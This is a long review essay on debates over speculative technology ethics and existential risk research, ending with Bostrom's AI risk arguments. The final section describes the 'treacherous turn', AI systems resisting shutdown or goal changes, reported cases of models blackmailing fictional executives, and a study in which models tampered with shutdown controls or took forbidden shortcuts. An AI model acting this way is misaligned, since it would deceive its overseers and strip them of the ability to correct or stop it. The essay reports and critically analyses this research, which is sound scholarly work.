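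In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) takes up an earlier warning that a present problem can distract from a more serious future one. He points out that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer in a year's time. He adds that the largest effects of emerging technologies are, by definition, still to come.

Roache's argument has the same weakness as the expected-value case for preventing extinction, since large enough stakes can make almost any scenario seem worth attention. She dealt mainly with the charge about scarce attention and set aside the other two, saying that they did not make a compelling case against speculation and that the problem of unintelligible questions arguably did not exist. Setting aside the charge about false foresight was a mistake, because her method weighs probability against stakes. If "if and then" reasoning makes remote events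 seem probable, an ethicist using that method will choose the wrong subjects.

### Speculation without prediction

Other defenders say that an imagined technology can be useful even if nobody ever builds it. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, draws on the history of environmental ethics to suggest that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, and let them see an issue differently and ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

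Present artificial placentas, for example, cannot replace pregnancy, but feminist scholars have imagined how doctors and courts would use one that could. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) describes an imagined future in which white women choose whether to use the device and black women are coerced into it. The scenario exaggerates existing inequalities in maternity care so that readers notice them. Johnson and Romanis insist that scholars must explain the value of such scenarios and must not treat the technology as inevitable, which is a large concession to Nordmann. A critic could also reply that scholars who care about these inequalities can study them directly in maternity wards.

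Speculation has a longer history in moral theory. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for instance, imagined a "God Machine" that in 2050 monitors everyone's thoughts and changes them just in time to prevent serious crimes. They used it to argue that we need not regret losing the freedom to do great wrong. Readers can learn from the argument without believing in the machine. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, accepts such unrealistic examples in moral theory if the philosopher can show that a principle should apply in such extreme conditions. He is much less tolerant of them in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues.

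Nordmann would agree with much of this. He sees nothing wrong with visions of immortality as a way for people to reflect on who they are and what they want, as long as nobody presents them as foresight. The dispute is therefore mostly about work that claims to guide decisions.

### Grunwald's middle position

The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts part of Nordmann's criticism but not his solution. In *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung*, Grunwald (2012) agrees that ethicists often pile one condition on another. They discuss the effects of products that companies might make if research went a certain way, when the opposite could equally well happen. No practical advice follows from such a chain of conditions.

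But he points out that Nordmann and Rip never said how futuristic was too futuristic, or counted how much of the literature went that far. A fair amount of it dealt with the toxicity of nanoparticles and justice for developing countries. He also argues that nobody can separate justified worries from idle ones in advance, and that ethicists who study only what is certain to happen will be too late to influence it.

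Grunwald proposes matching the kind of reflection to the quality of the available knowledge. Ethicists can give direct advice on the labelling and regulation of nanoparticles in food, and on the duties of manufacturers. When they know much less, as with early synthetic biology or radical enhancement, they should clarify concepts and identify what they need to find out. He calls this "explorative philosophy" to distinguish it from applied ethics. Its purpose is to prepare for later debates, so it should not produce rules.

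This is the most sensible position in the dispute, though Grunwald had an interest in it because his book was partly a research programme for a new institute of technology futures in Karlsruhe. The approach also depends on philosophers honestly labelling their work as exploration when funders and journalists would prefer advice.

Nordmann later extended his criticism to the anticipatory methods that funders had adopted as part of responsible innovation. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, summarises his complaint that these methods can blind people to what is already happening and give them an illusion of control. Urueña replies that Nordmann understands anticipation as knowledge of what may come, whereas many practitioners use scenarios to question present assumptions. Nordmann's and Grunwald's views have since become closer, and they wrote a chapter together in the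 collection *Hermeneutics, history, and technology* on how to assess technologies by interpreting what people say about the future.

### What became of Nordmann's futures?

Nordmann's examples of "if and then" reasoning included five futures that we can now compare with what has happened: the defeat of ageing, mind-reading through brain-machine interfaces, molecular manufacturing, machines held responsible for their own crimes, and diagnosis without treatment.

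Nobody has learned to stop ageing, and the record for the longest human life is still held by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. Nobody has built machines for molecular manufacturing either, which would assemble almost any product atom by atom and make goods abundant. But the forecast that Nordmann criticised was that these machines would take 20 to 50 years to arrive, so even the earliest date is 2027.

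Machines can now act as agents, but the law has not changed in the way that was expected. Companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, yet criminal law still holds people and organisations responsible for what machines do. Idaho and Utah have even passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

Diagnosis without treatment already existed in the 1990s, when people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, could take a direct genetic test but doctors had no way to slow the illness. This problem had helped to justify the ELSI programme. Nordmann admitted that it arises with any incurable disease, and doubted only that nanotechnology would make it much more common. Nordmann and Rip more usefully warned that extra data do not improve diagnosis unless doctors know what causes what. Genetic laboratories now routinely report "variants of uncertain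 significance", so a patient may learn that a gene is unusual without learning whether it will make them ill.

Brain-machine interfaces are the most instructive case because Nordmann quoted a prediction with a date. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, systems for paralysed patients could transmit 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thought this prediction relied on a misplaced faith in exponential growth.

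The arithmetic was even less reliable than he suggested. At eight bits a letter, 40 bits a minute is five letters a minute, whereas ordinary speech is about 150 words a minute, or roughly 7,200 bits. Patients would have reached the speed of ordinary speech around 2013 if their rate had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would have managed only about four words a minute in 2020 if it had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years.

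The workshop's guess was still only a few years early. Moran's *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (2026) describes people who communicate through implants at home "at speeds approaching natural conversation". Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to the nerve disease ALS, can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. Both accounts come from the same popular website, and "approaching" is vague, but the progress is far greater than Nordmann led his readers to expect.

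Harrell's implant picks up his attempts to speak, and implants like it do not read minds in the sense that worried privacy experts in 2006. Nordmann had stressed the difference between operating a device through effort and transmitting a thought, but that difference is getting smaller. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that a trial by Elon Musk's implant company has turned words a patient only imagined saying into audible speech, in the voice the patient had before falling ill.

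Scientists can also recover some language from brain activity without surgery. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 35 healthy volunteers to memorise sentences briefly and then type them. A neural network reconstructed the sentences from magnetic recordings of the brain, getting 29% of the characters wrong on average, with error rates ranging from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. With electrodes on the scalp, which are much cheaper and easier to wear, the average error rate was 65%.

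Private thought is harder to decode. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Jain (2026) explains that researchers have no way to record a person's spontaneous inner monologue alongside the brain activity, and so uses silent reading as a substitute. After about 49 hours of recordings from one participant, the decoder could identify words better than chance, and it was still improving with more data. This method needs too much recording for anyone to use it secretly on a stranger.

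Nordmann and Rip had expected slower sciences such as linguistics and cognitive psychology to hold back progress. But the neural networks in these two studies found patterns in the recordings without a settled theory of how the brain forms a thought. Lawmakers have also acted without such a theory. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Companies already sell headsets that record brain waves, so these laws have a use even though nobody can read thoughts at will.

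### What the comparison can show

The comparison gives both sides some support. Nordmann was right that the most dramatic futures, endless life and universal abundance, were not imminent, and an ethicist who spent the past two decades drafting rules for them would have helped nobody. But Roache was right that a remote possibility can become urgent within a career. Anyone who waited for products to appear before thinking about machine agency or brain privacy would have had very little time to prepare.

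Nordmann also listed immortality alongside a medical predicament that already existed. Grunwald's method would easily have separated the two, but it would probably have ranked machine agency too low, because there was little solid knowledge about it in 2007.

These five cases cannot settle the dispute. Nordmann chose them to illustrate a way of arguing, not to predict that none would come true. His one forecast, in a footnote, was that the economics of invasive enhancement looked "doomed from the start". That has held up so far, since speech implants go to patients, and healthy people cannot buy an implant to improve their memory. A technology's arrival also doesn't prove that early debate about it was useful. Showing that would require evidence that implant researchers or the lawmakers in Chile and Colorado used what the ethicists had written.

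### Is attention a fixed stock?

The objection that speculative topics take scarce attention from other work assumes that the supply of attention is fixed, like a cake to be divided, in Grunwald's comparison. He thinks the supply grew, because visions of nanotechnology attracted philosophers of mind, anthropologists and others who would never have written about the safety of nanoparticles.

Whether he is right depends on whose attention is at issue. A researcher has a fixed number of hours, and the ELSI programme has a fixed annual budget, so a grant for one project leaves less for the others. But a whole discipline can grow, and so can its funding. Rueda accepts that ethicists' time is scarce and treats its allocation as a matter of justice, but he notes that many people who wrote about enhancement also worked on vaccines or infectious disease. He concludes that enhancement deserves some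 attention, but less than the most serious problems.

Neither side has measured whether speculative work draws ethicists away from present problems. Rueda cites a study of bioethics and the philosophy of medicine in which enhancement showed the largest increase in publications of any subject in recent decades. That increase fits both views, because we don't know what the researchers would otherwise have written about. A better study would compare individual researchers' subjects before and after they took up a speculative topic. It would also check whether their grants came from new money or from a budget that would have paid for work on present problems. Experiments on whether warnings about future AI distract the public from AI's present harms address a different question, because they don't test what ethicists choose to study.

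When FHI gave up research on enhancement, it turned to superintelligence and global catastrophes, which were at least as speculative, rather than to deep-brain stimulation or the safety of new materials. This is weak evidence that researchers like these mostly take up another speculative subject when they drop one. Other people would probably have had to study the subjects Nordmann considered neglected.

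## Is existential risk too vague or too partisan a concept for a field?

Nordmann thought ethicists were studying the wrong technologies. Critics of existential risk research have a more basic objection to its central concept. Some think the concept is too vague to guide research, while others think it assumes a particular view of what the future should be like. Both objections are mainly about catastrophes that people survive. Human extinction is easy to understand, but Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is much harder to recognise.

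### A tyranny that lasts a thousand years

Suppose a totalitarian government takes over the world and rules for a thousand years. Then it falls, and humanity recovers completely. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe depends on whose definition one uses.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) rejects the simple definition of an existential catastrophe, which counts only extinction, because of a case in which a regime that nobody can overthrow lasts until a volcanic eruption ruins farming and everyone dies. Under that definition, the catastrophe happens at the eruption, although humanity had already lost most of its future when the regime took over.

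Bostrom requires the loss of potential to be permanent. By his definition, a tyranny that eventually falls was not an existential catastrophe, although it posed an existential risk because it might have lasted forever. But a historian writing in the regime's last year would probably have called the takeover an existential catastrophe, and would have had to retract that judgement a year later.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100, permanent tyranny is worth 0, and a free future seemed certain before the takeover. If the new regime has a 1% chance of ever falling, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the regime later falls. Such a fall would return the expected value to 100, a gain that Cotton-Barratt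 and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

If the regime had a 60% chance of falling, the takeover would cut the value by only 40%, to 60, and it is unclear whether that is a large fraction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests a threshold of 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept itself is somewhat arbitrary.

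In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He accepts that potential can be destroyed even if a remote chance of recovery remains, so a tyrannical takeover with a 1% chance of escape would qualify. If humanity did escape, it would regain something that had been destroyed, which is odd. Greaves shows why it is hard to find a better definition. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover does not reduce it, because humanity might still escape and reach that future. If potential means how well things would go if people always acted for the best, tyrannies would not count as existential catastrophes, since people who acted for the best would not run one. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value.

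A further problem is that expected value depends on somebody's probabilities. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose AI makes it impossible to overthrow, which only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, people's estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery is not itself the catastrophe. Greaves avoids counting it as one by asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal.

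In a 2023 paper, Torres compared five definitions and tentatively recommended using different ones for different purposes. "Extinction or the collapse of civilisation" would suit the public, and a definition based on expected value might be best for establishing the subject as an academic field. According to Sundaram and Mani, the other three are extinction alone, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and any catastrophe that is crushing for many generations. The thousand-year tyranny easily meets the last of these. This approach is practical, but two researchers using different definitions could give a minister opposite answers about the same event and both be correct.

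The example also shows that definitions based on future value can overlook harm to a very large number of people. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, about 100 billion people would live under the regime. Beard and Torres estimate that between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. Yet if humanity went on to flourish for a billion years, the tyranny would have taken up only a millionth of that time, and would count for very little if judged by its actual effect on the whole future.

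### What counts as potential?

Any claim that humanity has lost its potential depends on some idea of what a good future would contain. Bostrom made his explicit by counting it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", a level of development that allows nearly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by this definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals but make no major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. Bostrom need not think the two are equally bad, but maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, does not distinguish between them.

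Defining existential risk in terms of expected value does not settle the matter. A commenter on a forum post with the same title as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, complained that their definition "transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'". The commenter is right, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say openly that value means whatever we care about.

Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell which risks to remove until they know what they are protecting. They also doubt that Ord is neutral, since the last chapter of *The Precipice* is largely about settling space and going beyond human limits. Their objection is strong when the supposed risk is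 a peaceful world without new technology, which some people would welcome. It matters much less for an engineered pandemic or an asteroid, as they more or less admit when they say that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter.

People also disagree about who has to survive. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on extinction, finds no clear agreement on what the word means in these debates. Ord includes new moral agents that humans may give rise to, as the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) had already raised the possibility of a successor species better than ours. Greaves agrees that replacement by intelligent, sentient successors need not be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the survival of *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living humans what they want.

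Researchers can often study existential risk without agreeing on what it is, just as doctors can set a broken leg without agreeing on what health is. *Extinction of the human species* considers only the scenarios that bear on extinction, and Sundaram and Mani adopt a working definition that covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Both leave out stagnation. The vagueness does the most harm when someone combines different outcomes into one estimate. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, but his estimate also includes irreversible collapse, so readers can't tell from it how much of the risk is extinction.

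### The case against the techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp were working in the field, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at CSER, when they first published their critique in 2021. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and divide it into three parts. Transhumanism contributes the hope of richer, posthuman lives. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, so creating happy people is good in itself. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter most, at least in some decisions.

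Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, which few people hold in full, but they argue that it is a minority view even so. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 World Transhumanist Association members surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Neither result measures how many people would accept the conclusions of existential risk research. The second survey covered only the association's members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people share those members' views. They also accept that an unpopular moral view may be true, but argue that a small group should not settle the matter for everyone else while experts still disagree.

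The usual reply is that nobody has to be a utilitarian to oppose extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that many theories of value support reducing existential risk. Beard and Torres go further and say that every mainstream ethical theory seems to make causing human extinction, or even allowing it, a grave wrong. A philosopher who cares only about existing people can object to the deaths and the terror, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns does. The agreement is not complete. Greaves notes that some philosophers give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and that others think humans harm animals so much that our disappearance might be an improvement.

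Cremer and Kemp accept most of this but deny that it adequately defends longtermism. People who agree that extinction is terrible can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. The reply therefore strongly supports research on extinction, but gives much less support to the argument from the size of the future.

Cremer and Kemp therefore propose separating the philosophical questions from the scientific ones. Philosophers would study whether and why extinction is bad, and what kinds of society are worth having. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could turn one into extinction. A specialist in crop failure could then estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war without deciding what a posthuman future is worth. Greaves defends the broader concept but makes a similar suggestion, so the two sides are closer here than the tone of *Democratising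 Risk* suggests. She would let the concept remain a judgement about value and use it to pick out events for others to study in more neutral terms.

### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp's most serious practical criticism is that attempts to prevent an existential catastrophe could cause one, a danger they call "response risk". Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they keep afterwards. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the legal basis for mass surveillance. During the Cold War, the threat of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Fear of extinction could justify even greater powers than fear of war did.

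They find warning signs in Bostrom's work. In an early discussion of self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, he argued that a country's decision to develop them could count as an act of aggression and justify an attack. His 2019 paper on the vulnerable world makes the case for worldwide surveillance conditional on a dangerous invention, but it also includes a box of policy implications. In a later popular article, he urged people with influence over policing to consider fundamental changes. These passages weaken the defence that the paper was only a thought experiment, but they don't show him recommending a police state now. Cremer and Kemp also say that most people who hold such views don't want to justify atrocities.

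A subtler argument starts from the definition of existential catastrophe. If it includes permanent technological stagnation, giving up dangerous technology can never be safe. Bostrom once drew this conclusion himself: "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil". It then seems that humanity must either develop the dangerous technologies and police them very strictly, or stop and suffer the catastrophe of stagnation.

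Cremer and Kemp overstate this trap. Only permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's 2003 calculation implied that a delay of millions of years could be worth a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival. A fifty-year moratorium would be a negligible loss by that standard. Their complaint that researchers treated bans as hopeless without much evidence is stronger. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curbed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. It is a weak precedent for AI, which has a far larger commercial market. Opinion has also shifted since they first wrote, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

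Cremer and Kemp propose more democracy as a remedy. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, to recruit people of different backgrounds and beliefs, and to put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens before governments adopt them. Ethicists of emerging technology had already tried something similar, for instance in Arizona State's 2008 forum on human enhancement. Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill a sizeable share of them. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended stronger action than governments had taken.

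An assembly is a sensible way to find out whether people would accept more surveillance in return for less risk, but not how likely an eruption is. Elections don't reliably prevent the abuses that worry Cremer and Kemp, since their main examples, the Patriot Act and the president's control of nuclear weapons, come from a democracy. People not yet born can't vote, which gives longtermists a reason to want institutions that plan beyond the next election. These objections don't support leaving the decision to a few researchers and their donors.

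### Donors and pressure on critics

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's dependence on rich technologists makes the problem worse. They name Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and observe that donors often also hold advisory posts. Musk, for example, sat on CSER's advisory board. Cremer and Kemp believe the approach suits people who are helping to create the danger, because it treats advanced technology as necessary and focuses on making it safe.

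When they released the first version, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some colleagues had opposed publication, and some feared that the authors or their institutions would lose funding. She added that senior researchers had privately told them they were afraid to criticise the movement's leading figures. Beard and Torres also suggest that people may have censored themselves to protect funding.

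This is testimony from people with a grievance, and it does not show that a donor punished anyone. There is also evidence on the other side, since the largest donor later paid for the review by Jehn and colleagues, who included Kemp, and also funded GPI while David Thorstad worked there. But fear can silence critics even if donors are tolerant, and those who stayed silent left no publications to count. An anonymous survey of researchers, including those who have left the field, would be better evidence than either side has offered.

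### The humanities and the charge of eugenics

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to speaking of humanity as if everyone faced the same danger. They draw on existentialism, a philosophical tradition that starts from the individual's lived situation, in which existence is always risky. That risk is unequal because societies treat some bodies as inferior and leave some communities far more exposed than others. They conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only as a response to actual suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and economic oppression.

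Bostrom made such criticism easy when he described past wars and epidemics as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", meaning that they had not changed humanity's long-term fate. The description is both cold and false for the peoples of the Americas whom conquest and smallpox nearly wiped out, since their societies lost most of their future.

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer to argue that transhumanist thought contradicts itself. These German philosophers argued in the 1940s that the effort to master nature by reason can turn into a new kind of domination over people. Højme's criticism fits Bostrom's definition of technological maturity, which makes control over nature part of the goal.

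A pandemic researcher could accept much of the humanities critique and keep working. An engineered virus that killed everyone would kill the oppressed too, and they would probably die first. Concern for them is therefore a reason to study extinction, provided researchers also ask who would have food, shelter and medical care in a disaster. The critique is less convincing as an argument for dropping the subject, because preventing present injustice would not prevent an asteroid impact.

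Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a harsher charge in 2024. They group seven movements as "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and that the effort to build human-level AI continues its pursuit of a superior kind of being. Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less able people would have more children, as a possible existential risk, though he thought other developments would overtake the problem long before it mattered. Bostrom's old email gave the charge more force.

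In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the argument, the sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh argued that the acronym lumps together people with different histories and politics, including left-wing transhumanists. Defenders of enhancement also distinguish governments that sterilised people by force from parents or patients who choose a treatment for themselves. That distinction matters a great deal, but if only the rich could buy better genes, free choices could still produce the biological caste system that Cremer and Kemp fear.

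An idea's origins also can't show that it is false. Beard and Torres acknowledge in their history that some early conservationists and population scientists held racist views, but soil erosion is still a real problem. The charge is strongest against specific claims that repeat the old movement's assumptions, such as the inclusion of dysgenic pressures in a list of dangers to humanity. It is weakest against research on how to grow food under a darkened sky, which doesn't depend on any view about people's genes.

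### An eruption in the wrong place

Beard and Torres's third wave, the newest approach in the field, starts from the complaint that earlier researchers mostly listed hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses, and asked whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp share this complaint. Disaster researchers also look at exposure, which is who or what lies in a hazard's path, and vulnerability, which is how easily it comes to harm. The same earthquake can kill thousands in a city of badly built flats but hardly anyone in a desert. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adds the risks that people create when they respond to a threat.

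In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh made an early attempt to bring this thinking into the field. They started with "planetary boundaries", which are proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the climate and other natural systems. They then asked how much disturbance human society could absorb before it changed abruptly or irreversibly. Beard and Torres call the framework important but underdeveloped.

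In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that an ordinary hazard can ruin a society that is fragile enough, a possibility they called a "boring apocalypse". The same year Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying each catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In an asteroid strike, for example, the damaged system might be food production, the damage might spread through a cloud of dust, and the failure might be that nobody could deflect the asteroid.

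Research on moderate volcanic eruptions shows what this adds. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study, led by Mani, that looked for "pinch points" where volcanoes lie close to busy shipping lanes, undersea cables and other systems the world depends on. One is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where an eruption could trigger an undersea landslide that cuts cables, while ash and floating rock force ships to reroute.

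Such an eruption would rank far below a supervolcano on a list of hazards, because it would barely affect the climate. But the exposure is very high, since so much of East Asia's data and trade passes through the strait. Vulnerability depends on how many other cable routes exist, how fast repair ships can get there and how much stock factories keep. In December 2006 an earthquake off southern Taiwan set off landslides that broke nine cables, disrupting internet services and financial markets across the region for weeks. If governments responded to a larger communications failure by banning food exports, people in distant countries could go hungry.

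There is some evidence that an eruption's location can matter more than its size. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about a hundred times as large as the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, but the pinch-point researchers estimate that it did less than a fifth as much economic damage. The Icelandic ash closed much of Europe's airspace. Neither eruption came near a global catastrophe, and nobody has documented a moderate-sized eruption that did.

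Luke Kemp and ten colleagues applied similar thinking to global warming in "Climate Endgame" (2022). They argued that scientists had neglected the worst cases, and called for research on how heat, hunger, conflict and disease might make one another worse. They also proposed a stricter threshold for a global catastrophe, which would require the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already paid too much attention to extreme and implausible emissions scenarios. The two positions are compatible, because moderate warming could also do great harm to a fragile society.

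Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues brought these ideas together in 2025. In their framework, hazards interact with vulnerabilities, connections between systems amplify the damage, and some "latent" risks become active only after something else has gone wrong. Cremer and Kemp give an example that fits the last category. If people were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the cooling would fade within a few years, and the survivors would face very rapid warming on top of the war.

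### Can this approach set priorities?

Such an analysis is hard to turn into a probability. In an example with invented numbers for the Luzon Strait, the chance of an eruption capable of cutting the cables is 1 in 100 a year. If one occurs, there is a 1 in 5 chance that it cuts most of them and, if so, a 1 in 2 chance that repairs take months. The chance that the disruption then spreads to food supplies is 1 in 20, and the chance that governments make the shortage global is 1 in 5. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000 a year. But if each of the last four guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anything from 1 in 6,250 to 1 in 1.6 million. Real systems also have more possible paths to disaster than researchers can list.

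Defenders can fairly say that the older method has the same weakness. When Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, he had to judge how famine and political collapse would follow, but his single number doesn't show those steps. Researchers who write out the steps at least let others see which guess matters most.

Researchers still need to keep track of which outcome a number describes. Sundaram and Mani report an estimate by Michael Cassidy and Mani that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century could be as high as 1 in 6, and contrast it with Ord's 1 in 10,000. The larger figure is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7, the size of Tambora's in 1815. Ord estimated the chance that an eruption would destroy humanity's long-term potential, which Tambora did not do. Both figures could be right, so the contrast is not evidence that Ord underestimated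 the danger. Cassidy and Mani have a good case that governments should prepare better for large eruptions, but it rests on the harm such eruptions would do to people now.

Systems research is more useful for finding measures that help in many situations. Extra cable routes and repair ships would be valuable after an eruption, an earthquake or sabotage, and a government can see this without knowing the odds of each. However, international agreements usually deal with one kind of hazard at a time and often leave nobody responsible for shared weaknesses. A government that can afford repair ships or a vaccine factory, but not both, also still needs rough odds to choose between them. For now it would have to get most of those odds from the hazard-by-hazard estimates that third-wave researchers criticise.

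## What have the centres changed in AI research and in government?

AI companies and governments began to act on some of the field's ideas while researchers were still disputing what existential risk means. The most influential idea came from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that an AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity without malice or malfunction.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

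The argument rests on two claims that Bostrom had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have enormous skill and use it only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it might still be hard in practice to give a machine a particular goal, including one that respects people.

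The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for almost any goal. A paperclip-making AI can't make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't otherwise value its survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. More computing power and raw materials would help it too. The same applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease. People are a threat to such a system because they might interfere with it and they use resources.

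*Superintelligence* also warns that a machine with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer correct it. Bostrom called the change in its behaviour at that point the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would act.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the wide-ranging ability people have, but more of it. But the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence is believable only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing, so a machine that exceeds them in nearly every field should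 be able to do the same. Vincent Müller was already familiar with the argument, and Sandberg credits him with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. In the usual account of AI risk, the program can work out that it would win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone, but it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary, though they accept that powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

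In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the program could consider whether another goal is better and still reject it, because its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing them. A paperclip maximiser deciding whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always keep its goal.

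Häggström concedes that the paperclip maximiser would come to act morally if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and knowing them is enough to make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe, because the true morality could favour replacing them with happier beings.

His reply defeats the charge that the argument is invalid, but it assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his reasoning slightly circular. Developers train today's language models on human writing and then on examples of the behaviour they want, rather than writing one final goal into them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument about self-preservation. Staying switched on may help a system with one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole.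 An assistant built to finish a report and obey its user has a reason to stop when the user tells it to. Bostrom's argument is therefore a good reason to check what AI systems do, but it can't establish how likely a disaster is.

### What tests of AI models add

In 2025 several laboratories reported that AI models had resisted shutdown or blackmailed fictional executives. The settings were artificial, and later analysis traced much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a more ordinary test in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models routine computer jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to finish some analyses before its machine was due to be switched off. It could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Each of the seven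 jobs had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of them. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference. This is roughly the pattern instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale. But some of the shortcuts had little to do with survival or resources, and the test can't show what caused a model to take one.

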